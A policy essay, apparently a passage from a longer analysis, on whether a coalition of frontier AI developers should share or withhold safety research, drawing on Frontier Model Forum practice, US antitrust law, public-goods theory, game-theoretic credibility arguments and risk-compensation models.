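The agreement also limits what members can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as testing a company's models or repairing weaknesses in its systems. The limits presumably make companies more willing to share with competitors, but they also lower *V* for a holdout that mainly wants a better product.

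The Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026). Members had exchanged material including security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols, and the Forum said this had helped them make their models safer and more secure. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and evaluation datasets for handling dual-use prompts (requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose) in biology and cybersecurity.

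In the same update, the Forum said it plans to develop tools and other resources that would be useful beyond its membership but that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. It also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier AI developers.

The first year is good evidence that competitors can run a confidential exchange, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained from it. The update is the Forum's own account, and it has no figures on how much members shared and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Forum also does not describe any duty to hold back a model that fails a test, so we cannot infer from its experience whether a developer would accept a burdensome commitment to get the information.

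### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026 three of the Forum's members were using it to guard against adversarial distillation, a problem closer to their commercial interests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is adversarial when an outsider collects a large number of outputs from a competitor's model without permission and uses them to copy its abilities.

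The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies, and Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax extracted its model's capabilities. The three American companies had not yet provided evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation.

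Pooling information is useful here because each company sees only its own customers. If someone uses several companies' models to train a copy, each company may have too little information to recognise the copying. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* mentions account details, network origins and patterns of behaviour as information they could compare. Outsiders cannot reconstruct this information from published papers, because it comes from members' private records.

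Help with detecting unauthorised distillation may also be worth more to a developer than most safety research, because a company that stops a competitor from copying its model keeps most of the gain. American officials have estimated that such distillation costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. If that is even roughly right, this help could be a strong incentive for a holdout whose models others want to copy.

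So far the companies have not cooperated very closely. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The article in Just Security attributes this mainly to legal uncertainty, but says competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors' institute proposed legislation on the subject and supports a bill to create an exemption, so they have some stake in that explanation.

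Distillation, which copies a model through its outputs, may give a developer much of the model's ability, but it does not reliably carry over the safeguards. It therefore leaks capabilities more than safety knowledge. A holdout could catch up with members in what its models can do and still lack their methods for making models safe.

### What the knowledge is worth to a holdout

Even if a coalition can keep some safety knowledge to its members, a holdout may not much want it. A repository of jailbreaks is useful to a company with a capable model, safeguards that people try to bypass, and a team that can fix those safeguards. Such a company already resembles the Forum's members. A developer that releases its models with few safeguards would have little use for the repository and, as with ordinary research, would probably also lose the most by accepting the coalition's commitments.

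SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to be a more promising case. It competes directly with the Forum's members and could presumably use much of what they share, but Just Security notes that it is not a member. This is slight evidence that the information is not enough to attract developers. The company may have other reasons for staying out, though, and its absence alone doesn't show whether it considered joining or how much it valued the information.

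No start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Forum either. Such companies might gain a lot from warnings they could not produce themselves, if they had the staff to act on them.

Some of the most valuable information is about particular holdouts. Members cannot sensibly offer Moonshot a list of accounts they suspect it of using to copy their models. Information about distillation may attract other developers whose models are being copied, but it cannot attract the developers that members are trying to stop. If a coalition's main concern is that foreign developers will not accept its safety commitments, this information will do little to help.

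The Frontier Model Forum's plan to share with non-members would also make membership less attractive, although a pilot might still persuade a company to join by showing it that the information is more useful than it had realised. A pilot with a fixed end date would probably do this better than a permanent arrangement. But the Forum describes its aim as raising the standard of safety knowledge across the industry, and cutting companies off when the pilot ended would conflict with that aim.

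A coalition that wanted to be exclusive would still find some warnings hard to withhold. Suppose its members discover an attack that works on most models, including a holdout's. If they keep quiet, someone might use the holdout's model to cause serious harm, and the public reaction could hurt every developer. The members would therefore have a strong reason to warn the holdout. The holdout would know this, so it would expect to miss only less urgent information by staying out.

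A coalition can more easily refuse help from experienced staff or the use of a held-out test to a developer that hasn't joined, since going without them seldom puts the developer in immediate danger. The coalition can also provide these benefits to only a limited number of companies, so it would do best to offer them to the few large developers whose membership matters most.

### Competition law and exclusive research pools

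Companies that share research with some competitors and refuse it to others also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they will not consider whether the agreement did any good. They judge many others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

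Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* distinguishes a promise by competitors to slow down together from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The law firm thinks a court would view the two very differently. A coalition that offers research in return for safety commitments would combine them, at least if the commitments included holding back a model.

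The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Under its section *Rule of reason standard* in the United States Code, courts cannot treat a contract to carry out a joint venture as illegal per se. They must judge whether it is reasonable, considering its effects on competition, including competition in research. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages, instead of the triple damages the law normally allows.

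Just Security argues that the Act is seldom much help with AI security, because researchers need to contact each other quickly and a formal contract is often inappropriate. This is a good objection for urgent warnings, though it matters less for a coalition with a planned research programme, which would probably want a written contract anyway. But Holland & Knight describe the protection as partial, and calling an agreement a research venture may not protect a promise to delay a product.

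Keeping the research from outsiders carries its own antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies planning to work together on safety to assess whether the arrangement might exclude competitors. Aicentral's commentary cites an argument that even Project Glasswing, which gives only members access to Anthropic's model, could violate section 1.

To attract a holdout, the research has to be valuable enough for the holdout to change its behaviour to get it. But the more a developer needs the research to compete, the stronger its argument that members harmed competition by withholding it. The coalition would presumably face less legal risk if any developer could join on the same terms and those terms were clearly related to safety. It would face more risk if it turned away a company willing to accept them, as the members of a small testing club might want to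 do.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. He said some useful forms of coordination would need government support, such as mediation or an antitrust waiver. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

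Competition officials were also sceptical about a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies seemed to be "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

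OpenAI's view seems reasonable for most of what a research pool would contain. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and much of what the Forum's members exchange is similar. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The view is less convincing for an agreement on when companies will release models.

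Reassurance from officials does not prevent private lawsuits either. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remarks about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Their allegations concern the pace of development, not shared safety research, but a coalition that tied its research to a slowdown could face a similar claim.

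Guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, and most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred it to a formal exemption. One of them said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, but a coalition could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but acceptable for a research programme. A letter can also be withdrawn. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the letters in July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew one it had issued in 1987.

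U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a narrow exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help each other deal with a list of serious risks, including weapons development, loss of control over AI systems and distillation by hostile countries. It would also protect agreements to delay a model for the same purpose, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Google welcomed the bill in a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026). In September, Claims Journal reported that legislators had added the bill to an annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year.

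The bill would do more to help members share research with each other than to help them keep it from a holdout. Its exemption for sharing information does not permit boycotts, and companies that rely on it would have to prove that they acted almost entirely to reduce one of the listed risks. That might be hard for members that withheld a finding to pressure a competitor. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase those risks overall. An exclusive pool might increase those risks if it left a large developer open to an attack that its members knew how to prevent.

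## The case for giving safety knowledge to everyone

People who want companies to share safety research with everyone point out that an accident at one developer can harm all the others. If a developer outside the coalition releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid, the coalition's members lose electricity too. They may also face hurried new laws and customers who no longer trust AI. Members therefore benefit when outsiders become safer, and sharing findings is an easy way to help because copying them takes almost no effort. On this view, a coalition that withholds safety research to trade it for membership leaves a danger in place.

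### Total effort, best effort and the weakest participant

How much members gain from a safer holdout depends on how different developers' efforts combine. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* classifies global public goods by how such efforts combine, and AI Impacts (2016) reproduced the classification and applied it to advanced AI. Three of the categories are relevant to sharing research. The table adds AI examples to Barrett's.

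| Kind of good | What the supply depends on | One of Barrett's examples | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Reducing the amount of fraud that people commit with AI |
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Defence against asteroids | Inventing a way to detect when a model is lying |
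| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Keeping instructions for a biological weapon out of every capable model's answers |

AI Impacts treated the technical problem of making advanced AI safe as a single-best-effort problem, at least when considered in isolation. One country might gain enough from a solution to pay for it alone, so AI Impacts expected a serious attempt as long as countries were not racing each other. The article described a future in which governments lead AI development, but a large company could also gain enough to pay for a solution alone.

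Inventing a safety method fits that category, because the world needs only one good version. Using the method is different, because someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and pick the one with the poorest safeguards. If a holdout's model is as capable as the members' models and has no safeguards, the members' safeguards achieve very little.

Preventing accidents is somewhere between a weakest-link problem and an aggregate-effort problem. Suppose four members each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, a holdout has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is about 13.5%. It falls to 11.8% if all four members halve their own risk, but to 8.7% if only the holdout does. Members who already have a good safety method would therefore reduce the overall risk more by getting the holdout to use it than by making their own models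 much safer.

This is probably the best argument for universal access, but it doesn't extend to commitments to hold back a dangerous model. Those belong in a separate category that Barrett calls mutual restraint, which covers goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as not testing nuclear weapons. Free research may help a developer recognise that its model is dangerous, but holding the model back still means giving up the revenue from releasing it.

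### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues sort parts of AI safety into the same three categories. They suggest that common standards for assessing models need an aggregate effort, because otherwise developers may move to countries with lighter rules. They treat basic monitoring as a weakest-link problem that countries have to solve wherever people build or deploy AI, just as every country has to detect a disease to keep it from spreading. Their example of a single best effort is a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. For such work, they recommend concentrating resources on the main technical problems and then sharing the solution globally.

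At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for countries to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues compare their statement with three others from the same year and find that the four describe different goods. The Venice group emphasised technical safety measures. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, emphasised scientific understanding of AI. A report released in Shanghai emphasised the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included institutions and infrastructure as well.

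Blomquist and colleagues say that treating AI safety as a global public good implies that everyone should have access to safety knowledge, whether or not they have contributed. This is a proposal about how to treat the knowledge, and a coalition that could keep a method secret could reject it.

One difficulty Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge is that responsibility may become too diffuse. At present people can reasonably demand that the few companies and countries building advanced AI make it safe, and those companies and countries might find it convenient to describe safety as everyone's job. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building on national and regional rules first, as happened with nuclear and aviation safety, so that it stays clear who has to do what.

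Another difficulty is that companies may do less research if they have to give it away. Suppose a project costs 20 and would bring a company 12 from fewer failures and 10 from a lead over its competitors. The company will fund the project if it can keep the results. If it has to publish them immediately, it loses the lead and won't fund the project, so nobody gets the results. Supporters of universal access need an answer to this, and one they can give is that governments or charities should pay for such work.

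Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which a safety measure may require or produce more capable AI. They think companies can share some work with little risk of this, including incident-response plans, tools that detect harmful content and basic shutdown mechanisms. Improvements in reliability are harder to separate from general progress. They suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the useful parts of sensitive research and withhold the rest. This would not answer the objection that shared safety methods encourage developers to race.

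Concern about fairness partly supports free access. Developing countries may see safety requirements as another obstacle set up by countries that are already ahead, as many saw limits on emissions. Free research would lower the cost of meeting the requirements, but developing countries would still need specialists to apply it, and most of those specialists work in a few places.

### Whether members would carry out the threat

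A coalition that offers research only to members is also threatening to withhold it from everyone else. Suppose a developer refuses to join. The members must then decide whether to share a finding that would make that developer's models safer, but withholding it can no longer change the refusal.

Let *H* be the harm that members can expect from the added risk if they withhold the finding, and *K* the competitive advantage they get from keeping it. Sharing gives them neither, so withholding leaves them better off by *K* − *H*. Unless they care about something beyond this one decision, they will carry out the threat only if

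*K* > *H*.

Suppose the finding would lower the chance of a serious accident at the holdout by two percentage points, and the accident would cost the members 500. Then *H* is 10. If keeping the finding to themselves is worth only 4 to the members commercially, they do better by sharing it. A holdout that can roughly estimate these numbers will expect to get the finding anyway, so the offer gives it no reason to join.

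As with urgent warnings about attacks, the threat to withhold research is least believable when the research would prevent the worst accidents, because *H* is largest then. It is more believable for a technique that mainly makes a product cheaper or more reliable. This is a problem for a safety coalition, because it most wants developers to use the research that it can least believably threaten to withhold.

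*H* is also small when the holdout would ignore the finding. Members could then withhold it with little harm to themselves, but the holdout would not miss it.

Members usually can't publish a finding and still keep it from one holdout, so they also have to withhold it from small companies, university researchers and developers they were never trying to recruit. Any of these might have used it to prevent an accident, so *H* includes the added risk from all of them. Members could send the finding privately to some outsiders, but each additional recipient makes a leak to the holdout more likely.

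However, *H* counts only the harm to members, and most victims of an accident may have no connection with AI companies. If *K* is 15 and *H* is 10, members gain by withholding the finding even if this causes 100 in harm to the rest of the world. The threat to withhold it is then credible, but its credibility is not a reason to support it.

A holdout may be unsure what members will do. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that they will really withhold the research, the joining condition becomes

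*q* × *aV*(*d*/*T*) + *E* > *c*.

In the earlier worked example, a twelve-month lead was worth 50 to a developer that would use all the research, and joining cost 30. If joining has no other benefits, that developer joins only if it thinks members are more than 60% likely to carry out the threat.

Members could try to bind themselves in advance, for example with a contract that forbids releasing pooled research without unanimous consent. This would stop one worried member from giving the research away on its own, but the members could still all agree to release it once a developer had refused to join, when they would share a reason to do so.

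A better reply is that members have a reputation to protect. Withholding the finding in the first example leaves them 6 worse off, because *H* is 10 and *K* is 4. But if other developers see that refusing to join has consequences, they may be more likely to join later. If a new member is worth 20 to the coalition, withholding is worthwhile when it raises the chance of gaining one by more than 30 percentage points.

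The small number of frontier developers weakens this reply. When only one holdout is left, members have nobody else to influence, so they should give it the research. If the second-to-last holdout can foresee that, it learns little from how members treat it, and the same reasoning applies to the one before. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. In practice, developers don't know how many competitors will appear or how stubborn the members are, so a reputation may still have some effect.

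Members can also build a reputation for toughness with a single holdout, because they produce new research all the time. A company that has gone without that research for a year has better evidence of the members' resolve than any announcement. During that year, however, the members live with the added risk. If an accident happened and journalists discovered that the coalition had withheld the fix, the damage to its reputation for caring about safety would probably matter more to the coalition than its reputation for toughness.

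### Excluding the United States from climate research

Economists examined the same problem after the United States withdrew in 2001 from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse-gas emissions. In *Back to Kyoto?*, Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) asked whether the European Union, Japan and Russia could bring the United States back by offering it joint research on technology only if it accepted its emissions target. Their model divided the world economy into six regions and assumed that research both raises growth and reduces emissions per unit of output.

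In the model, some knowledge spreads to every country, and research partners get an additional share. Buchner and colleagues varied the size of that share. They also assumed that countries could not trade emission permits. Trading makes targets cheaper to meet, which reduces the value of new technology, so excluding it gave the research offer its best chance of working.

When the partners' additional share was large enough, all the countries did better with full cooperation on climate and research than with the United States outside the climate agreement and no joint research. The United States was the hardest to satisfy. But in the period to 2010, it did even better by joining the research and ignoring the emissions target, at every size of additional share that Buchner and colleagues tried. The offer could work only if the other countries would actually keep the United States out of the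 research unless it accepted the target.

Buchner and colleagues made this a formal condition. The European Union, Japan and Russia must each be better off excluding the United States from joint research than including it while it free-rides on their emissions cuts. Otherwise the United States can reject the emissions target and wait for the others to invite it into the research anyway.

They concluded that their results did not seem to support the linkage as an effective way to get the United States to ratify the treaty. They then examined Barrett's alternative of cooperating on technology instead of limiting emissions.

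*H* leaves out another drawback of excluding a large partner from joint research, which is that the others lose the ideas it would have contributed. A coalition that refused to do research with a leading AI developer would lose access to that developer's staff and models. The coalition has more reason to want a larger developer to join, but it also loses more by shutting that developer out of shared projects.

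Countries that share climate technology compete less directly than companies selling similar chatbots, so *K* may be larger in AI. The climate finding also comes from a model rather than a real attempt to exclude anyone.

### Nuclear locks and help for a rival

Countries have sometimes decided to make a rival safer. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which are locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this as a precedent for helping Chinese developers make their AI safer. The reasoning is that the United States may want safer competitors for the sake of its own safety.

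For the locks, *H* was clearly greater than *K*. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the United States would have gained little from the Soviet Union's poor control of its weapons. An AI company has a harder choice, because a competitor's weak safeguards are less certain to hurt it and it may win customers if the competitor's product fails.

How much a country has to reveal also depends on the kind of help. Explaining what a lock is for and how it works in general reveals fairly little. Helping another country's engineers fit one to a particular warhead could require both sides to discuss the weapon's design, and much of what the engineers need may be tacit knowledge. The recipient might also worry that its rival had built in a way to disable the weapon.

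AI developers could have similar problems. One company can easily tell another to monitor a model's actions for signs of sabotage. But to help install the monitor, the first company's engineers might have to see how the second trains and runs its models, which neither company would like. Publishing everything a company can write down would not provide this kind of help.

RAND also concludes from the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. This is a reason for a coalition not to cut off a holdout completely. If the coalition later discovered an urgent flaw in the holdout's models, there might be nobody at the holdout who knew and trusted the coalition's researchers.

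RAND also warns that the United States should not advance China's AI capabilities while trying to make Chinese systems safer. It suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. These are probably among the easiest things to share with everyone, which would also make them a poor reward for joining a coalition.

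### Publishing safety findings and licensing the rest

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a compromise, an AI Safety Project that would be an international laboratory modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. Leading researchers would work there with large amounts of computing power and access to developers' models. Members would pay for the work collectively because safety, as a public good, may otherwise be underfunded.

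The project would publish findings relevant to safety for use worldwide. Members would collectively own its other commercially valuable innovations or get affordable licences to use them, which would give countries a reason to take part. Ho and colleagues cite CERN's handling of its intellectual property as a precedent. They make the suggestion in a footnote, without working out the details, and they have states in mind as members. A coalition of companies could adopt the same division, although competition law would probably be a greater obstacle for companies than for states.

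The division largely solves the credibility problem. Members would keep the innovations with a high *K* and a low *H*, which they would be willing to deny to a holdout, and give away the findings they could not credibly threaten to withhold.

But outsiders would then get safety research as soon as members did, so *d* would be zero and the whole incentive to join would have to come from *E*. In the worked example, where joining cost 30, the licences and any other benefits would have to be worth more than 30. A safety laboratory might not produce that much of commercial value, because most of its staff would be working on safety.

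Commercial innovations, such as a cheaper way to run a model, could induce even careless developers to join the coalition, whereas safety research appeals most to careful ones. But these innovations would also help careless developers build or sell more powerful systems, so the coalition would have to be fairly confident that those developers would keep their commitments.

Deciding what counts as a safety finding would also be difficult. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make models do what people want, and it helped turn them into successful products. Members of the AI Safety Project might have called it a safety finding and published it, or called it a commercial innovation and charged for it. Since they would profit from the second choice, someone else should probably decide.

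Members might also publish a method but keep the software that makes it fast. Outsiders could then use the method, but their products would be slower. That would preserve some incentive to join, but it would raise the safety tax for the developers that free publication was supposed to help.

Ho and colleagues mention other ways to encourage countries to join an international AI regime, including access to advanced AI and computing resources. Countries could also restrict imports of AI from places that an international body has not certified, much as they can keep out flights from places without aviation certification. None of these incentives requires anyone to keep safety research secret. A coalition with enough of them could publish all its safety findings and still have something to offer a holdout, but the research would no longer be what persuaded the holdout to join.

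### The charge of safety hoarding

Some advocates of openness accuse AI companies of "safety hoarding", which means delaying or withholding important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might want to be the only one able to advertise a more reliable model. It might also expect future laws to require a technique that its competitors don't yet have.

Advocates of openness object when companies withhold useful methods that other developers could safely adopt. The objection doesn't cover results too minor to justify the time it takes to write a good paper. Advocates may also accept that companies should keep quiet about a jailbreak that still works.

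Supporters of sharing safety research with everyone argue that if companies withhold it, researchers at different companies may spend months solving the same problem, and outsiders may build more capable models without protections that already exist. Publication also lets more people check whether a method works, including researchers with no stake in the company's reputation.

Advocates of openness think the world is safer if every developer can use a safety technique from the start, even if some choose not to. One possible defence of hoarding is that it could leave the safest company in charge. If regulators eventually require a technique that only one developer has, its less careful competitors will have to stop. The advocates reply that those competitors can keep operating without the technique until the requirement takes effect.

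This reply is convincing when a company hoards research for its own benefit. It is less convincing against a coalition that offers the research in exchange for safety commitments, because a developer that accepts may become much safer than the research alone would have made it.

Suppose a holdout has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a year. A new method would reduce this to 5%, and the method together with the coalition's commitments would reduce it to 2%. If the members publish the method, the holdout has a 40% chance of using it, so its expected risk is 8%. If they withhold it, the risk is 2% if the holdout joins and 10% if it does not. Withholding therefore leads to a lower expected risk than publishing only if it makes the holdout more than 25% likely to join. If the holdout were certain to use the published method, the threshold would be 62.5%.

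The numbers are invented, and counting only one outsider biases them in the coalition's favour. Every other developer that would have used the published method adds to the safety lost by withholding it, so the chance of recruitment would have to be higher to justify doing so.

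## The case for withholding some safety research

Some people want developers to keep certain safety findings private even if doing so never persuades anyone to join a coalition. A finding may help others build more powerful systems or help attackers. It may also make a dangerous system seem safe, so that developers release it when they would otherwise have held it back. These concerns are about how people would use the research, so a developer's offer to join the coalition would not by itself be a reason to share it.

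### Safety research that makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common example of dual-use research. A language model trained only on text from the web continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wants. In feedback training, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give such answers. This makes the first model less likely to say harmful things, and also better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for.

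*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it improves performance as well as safety. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the release of ChatGPT appears to have sped up AI progress and added to the hype around it.

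It doesn't follow that safety researchers should have kept the method secret. Companies already had a strong commercial reason to make models follow instructions and would probably have found a way before long. If so, the harm from publishing was that useful chatbots arrived somewhat earlier, though nobody knows by how much. Even a year might matter if the investment that followed left less time for safety research. But researchers also learned a lot about the method's weaknesses by using it on real models. The argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the method.

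Interpretability research may lead to the same problem, because engineers who understood how a model reaches its answers might also see how to improve them. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports this work but does not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He guesses the field is not yet near findings that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thinks secrecy now would hinder its growth. But he expects that if researchers ever understand models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they will come across serious capability improvements first, so they would need to start working privately before they find those improvements.

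Soares would like researchers from different organisations to form a network in which they share their findings freely and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. As a precaution, the network would exclude people its members did not trust, however much they offered, and it could admit a careful academic who had nothing to give in return. Its members might not overlap much with those of a coalition of developers, since most developers are trying to build more capable models.

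A company would find the promise hard to keep. An engineer who has learned from the network why models make a certain mistake cannot easily forget it when designing the next model, and other members could rarely prove where the idea came from. The network would also have to stay fairly small to limit leaks. If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 33% in a network of 20 people and 64% in a network of 50.

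Soares acknowledges that restricting research has real downsides, and he thinks keeping direct capabilities research private is much more important. On his view, a coalition that restricted its interpretability findings while its members kept publishing better training methods would have its priorities backwards.

Researchers also have to recognise when to withhold a finding. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one, which is a reason to wait when the effects are uncertain. They also worry that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to use published findings to build and release powerful models.

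Both points are stronger for findings that mainly improve capabilities than for findings that mainly prevent accidents. Withholding a method that would have prevented a disaster can also have irreversible results, and the least careful developers need such methods most.

### Findings that help attackers

Some safety research describes how safeguards fail, or how to tell whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers need this information to protect their models, but it may also help someone misuse them. This is why some test sets are restricted and some collections of jailbreaks are kept private. Bucknall and colleagues add that tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national security information, which could leak to research partners.

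The case for withholding a finding depends largely on whether defenders or attackers can act on it first. If developers can fix a weakness in a week and attackers would need a month to exploit it, developers should hear about it quickly. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot fix their copies, and attackers may be able to exploit a published weakness for as long as anyone runs the model.

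Companies usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Wasil and colleagues describe several, such as sharing a finding only with trusted researchers, releasing it in stages, or letting approved people use a system without giving them a copy. A company can often explain a defence publicly and leave out the details of the attack, but this doesn't work when the defence makes the attack obvious.

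A coalition that withheld findings to keep them secure would have to judge each developer by whether it could protect them. It might then share findings with a holdout that has good security and withhold them from a member that doesn't.

### Risk compensation

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Taking more risk in response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples and says the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI may be different because companies also take risks to get ahead of their competitors.

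Let *r* be a firm's risk per unit of speed and *s* its speed, so that its total risk is *r* × *s*. If a new technique lowers the first to *r*′ and the firm responds by raising its speed to *s*′, total risk rises when

*s*′/*s* > *r*/*r*′.

For example, if the technique halves the risk per unit of speed, a firm that doubles its speed is as dangerous as before, and one that triples its speed carries 1.5 times its original risk (3 × ½).

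A firm might knowingly make such a choice because it profits from moving faster while others bear much of the risk. Two models from 2022 describe when competitors would do so.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a new technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster, which would hurt both states. Each state learns more over time, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

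A state gets 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if its rival wins. Here *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much each state minds losing. A disaster is therefore worse than defeat, but states with high enmity will risk a lot to avoid defeat.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states use the most powerful version they can at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. A technique that lowered the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore lead both states to stop holding back, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise.

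Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for states that are level in the race, provided the weaker version is safe enough and its effectiveness is in a middle range. Both states use the weaker version when the risk of the powerful version is above a threshold. If a safety improvement brings that risk to just below the threshold, both switch to the powerful version and total risk jumps. Further improvements then reduce total risk.

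Publishing safety research can increase the chance of a disaster if it leads a company to sell a riskier product. For example, an AI company might have a cautious product with a 2% chance of a disaster that would lose it 100, and a more powerful product with a 20% chance. The powerful product would earn an extra 10 but add 18 to the company's expected loss, so the company sells the cautious one. Researchers then publish a technique that lowers the powerful product's risk to 8%. That product now adds only 6 to the expected loss, so the company switches, and the chance of a disaster rises from 2% to 8%. Any technique that left the powerful product with a risk between 2% and 12% would also raise the chance of a disaster by making the company switch. A technique that lowered the risk to 1% would make the world safer, even though the company would still switch.

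If the powerful product earned an extra 30, the company would already be selling it at a risk of 20%, and the first technique would reduce that risk to 8%. Shared safety knowledge is therefore more likely to help when competitors are desperate to win, because they are already using their most dangerous technology and a safety improvement cannot lead them to adopt it. Shared safety research is most likely to raise total risk when it reaches developers who have been holding back and makes the dangerous technology just safe enough for them to start using it.

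### How likely total risk is to rise

In the second model, by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two other researchers, companies choose between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app of the model with Trager, explains that a safety breakthrough lets companies get the same performance at less risk, but also makes it more attractive to trade some of that safety for better performance. Competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. However, safety improvements always reduce risk for a company so close to the limit of what it can build that further performance would be prohibitively expensive, because it cannot easily speed up.

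Modeling Cooperation say that total risk can also rise above its original level in this model, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the winner of the competition depends on performance in a particular way. They consider this highly unlikely in practice.

The difference between the two models may come partly from the choices they allow. The states in the first model can choose from only a few versions of the technology, so a small improvement can cause a large change in behaviour. A company that can adjust its speed gradually will probably offset part of an improvement more often than it reverses one. But companies make some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release an AI system, and the first model describes those better.

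Both models suggest that careless developers are among the safest recipients of a pure safety technique, because they have little caution left to give up. But they are probably the worst recipients of a finding that also improves capabilities.

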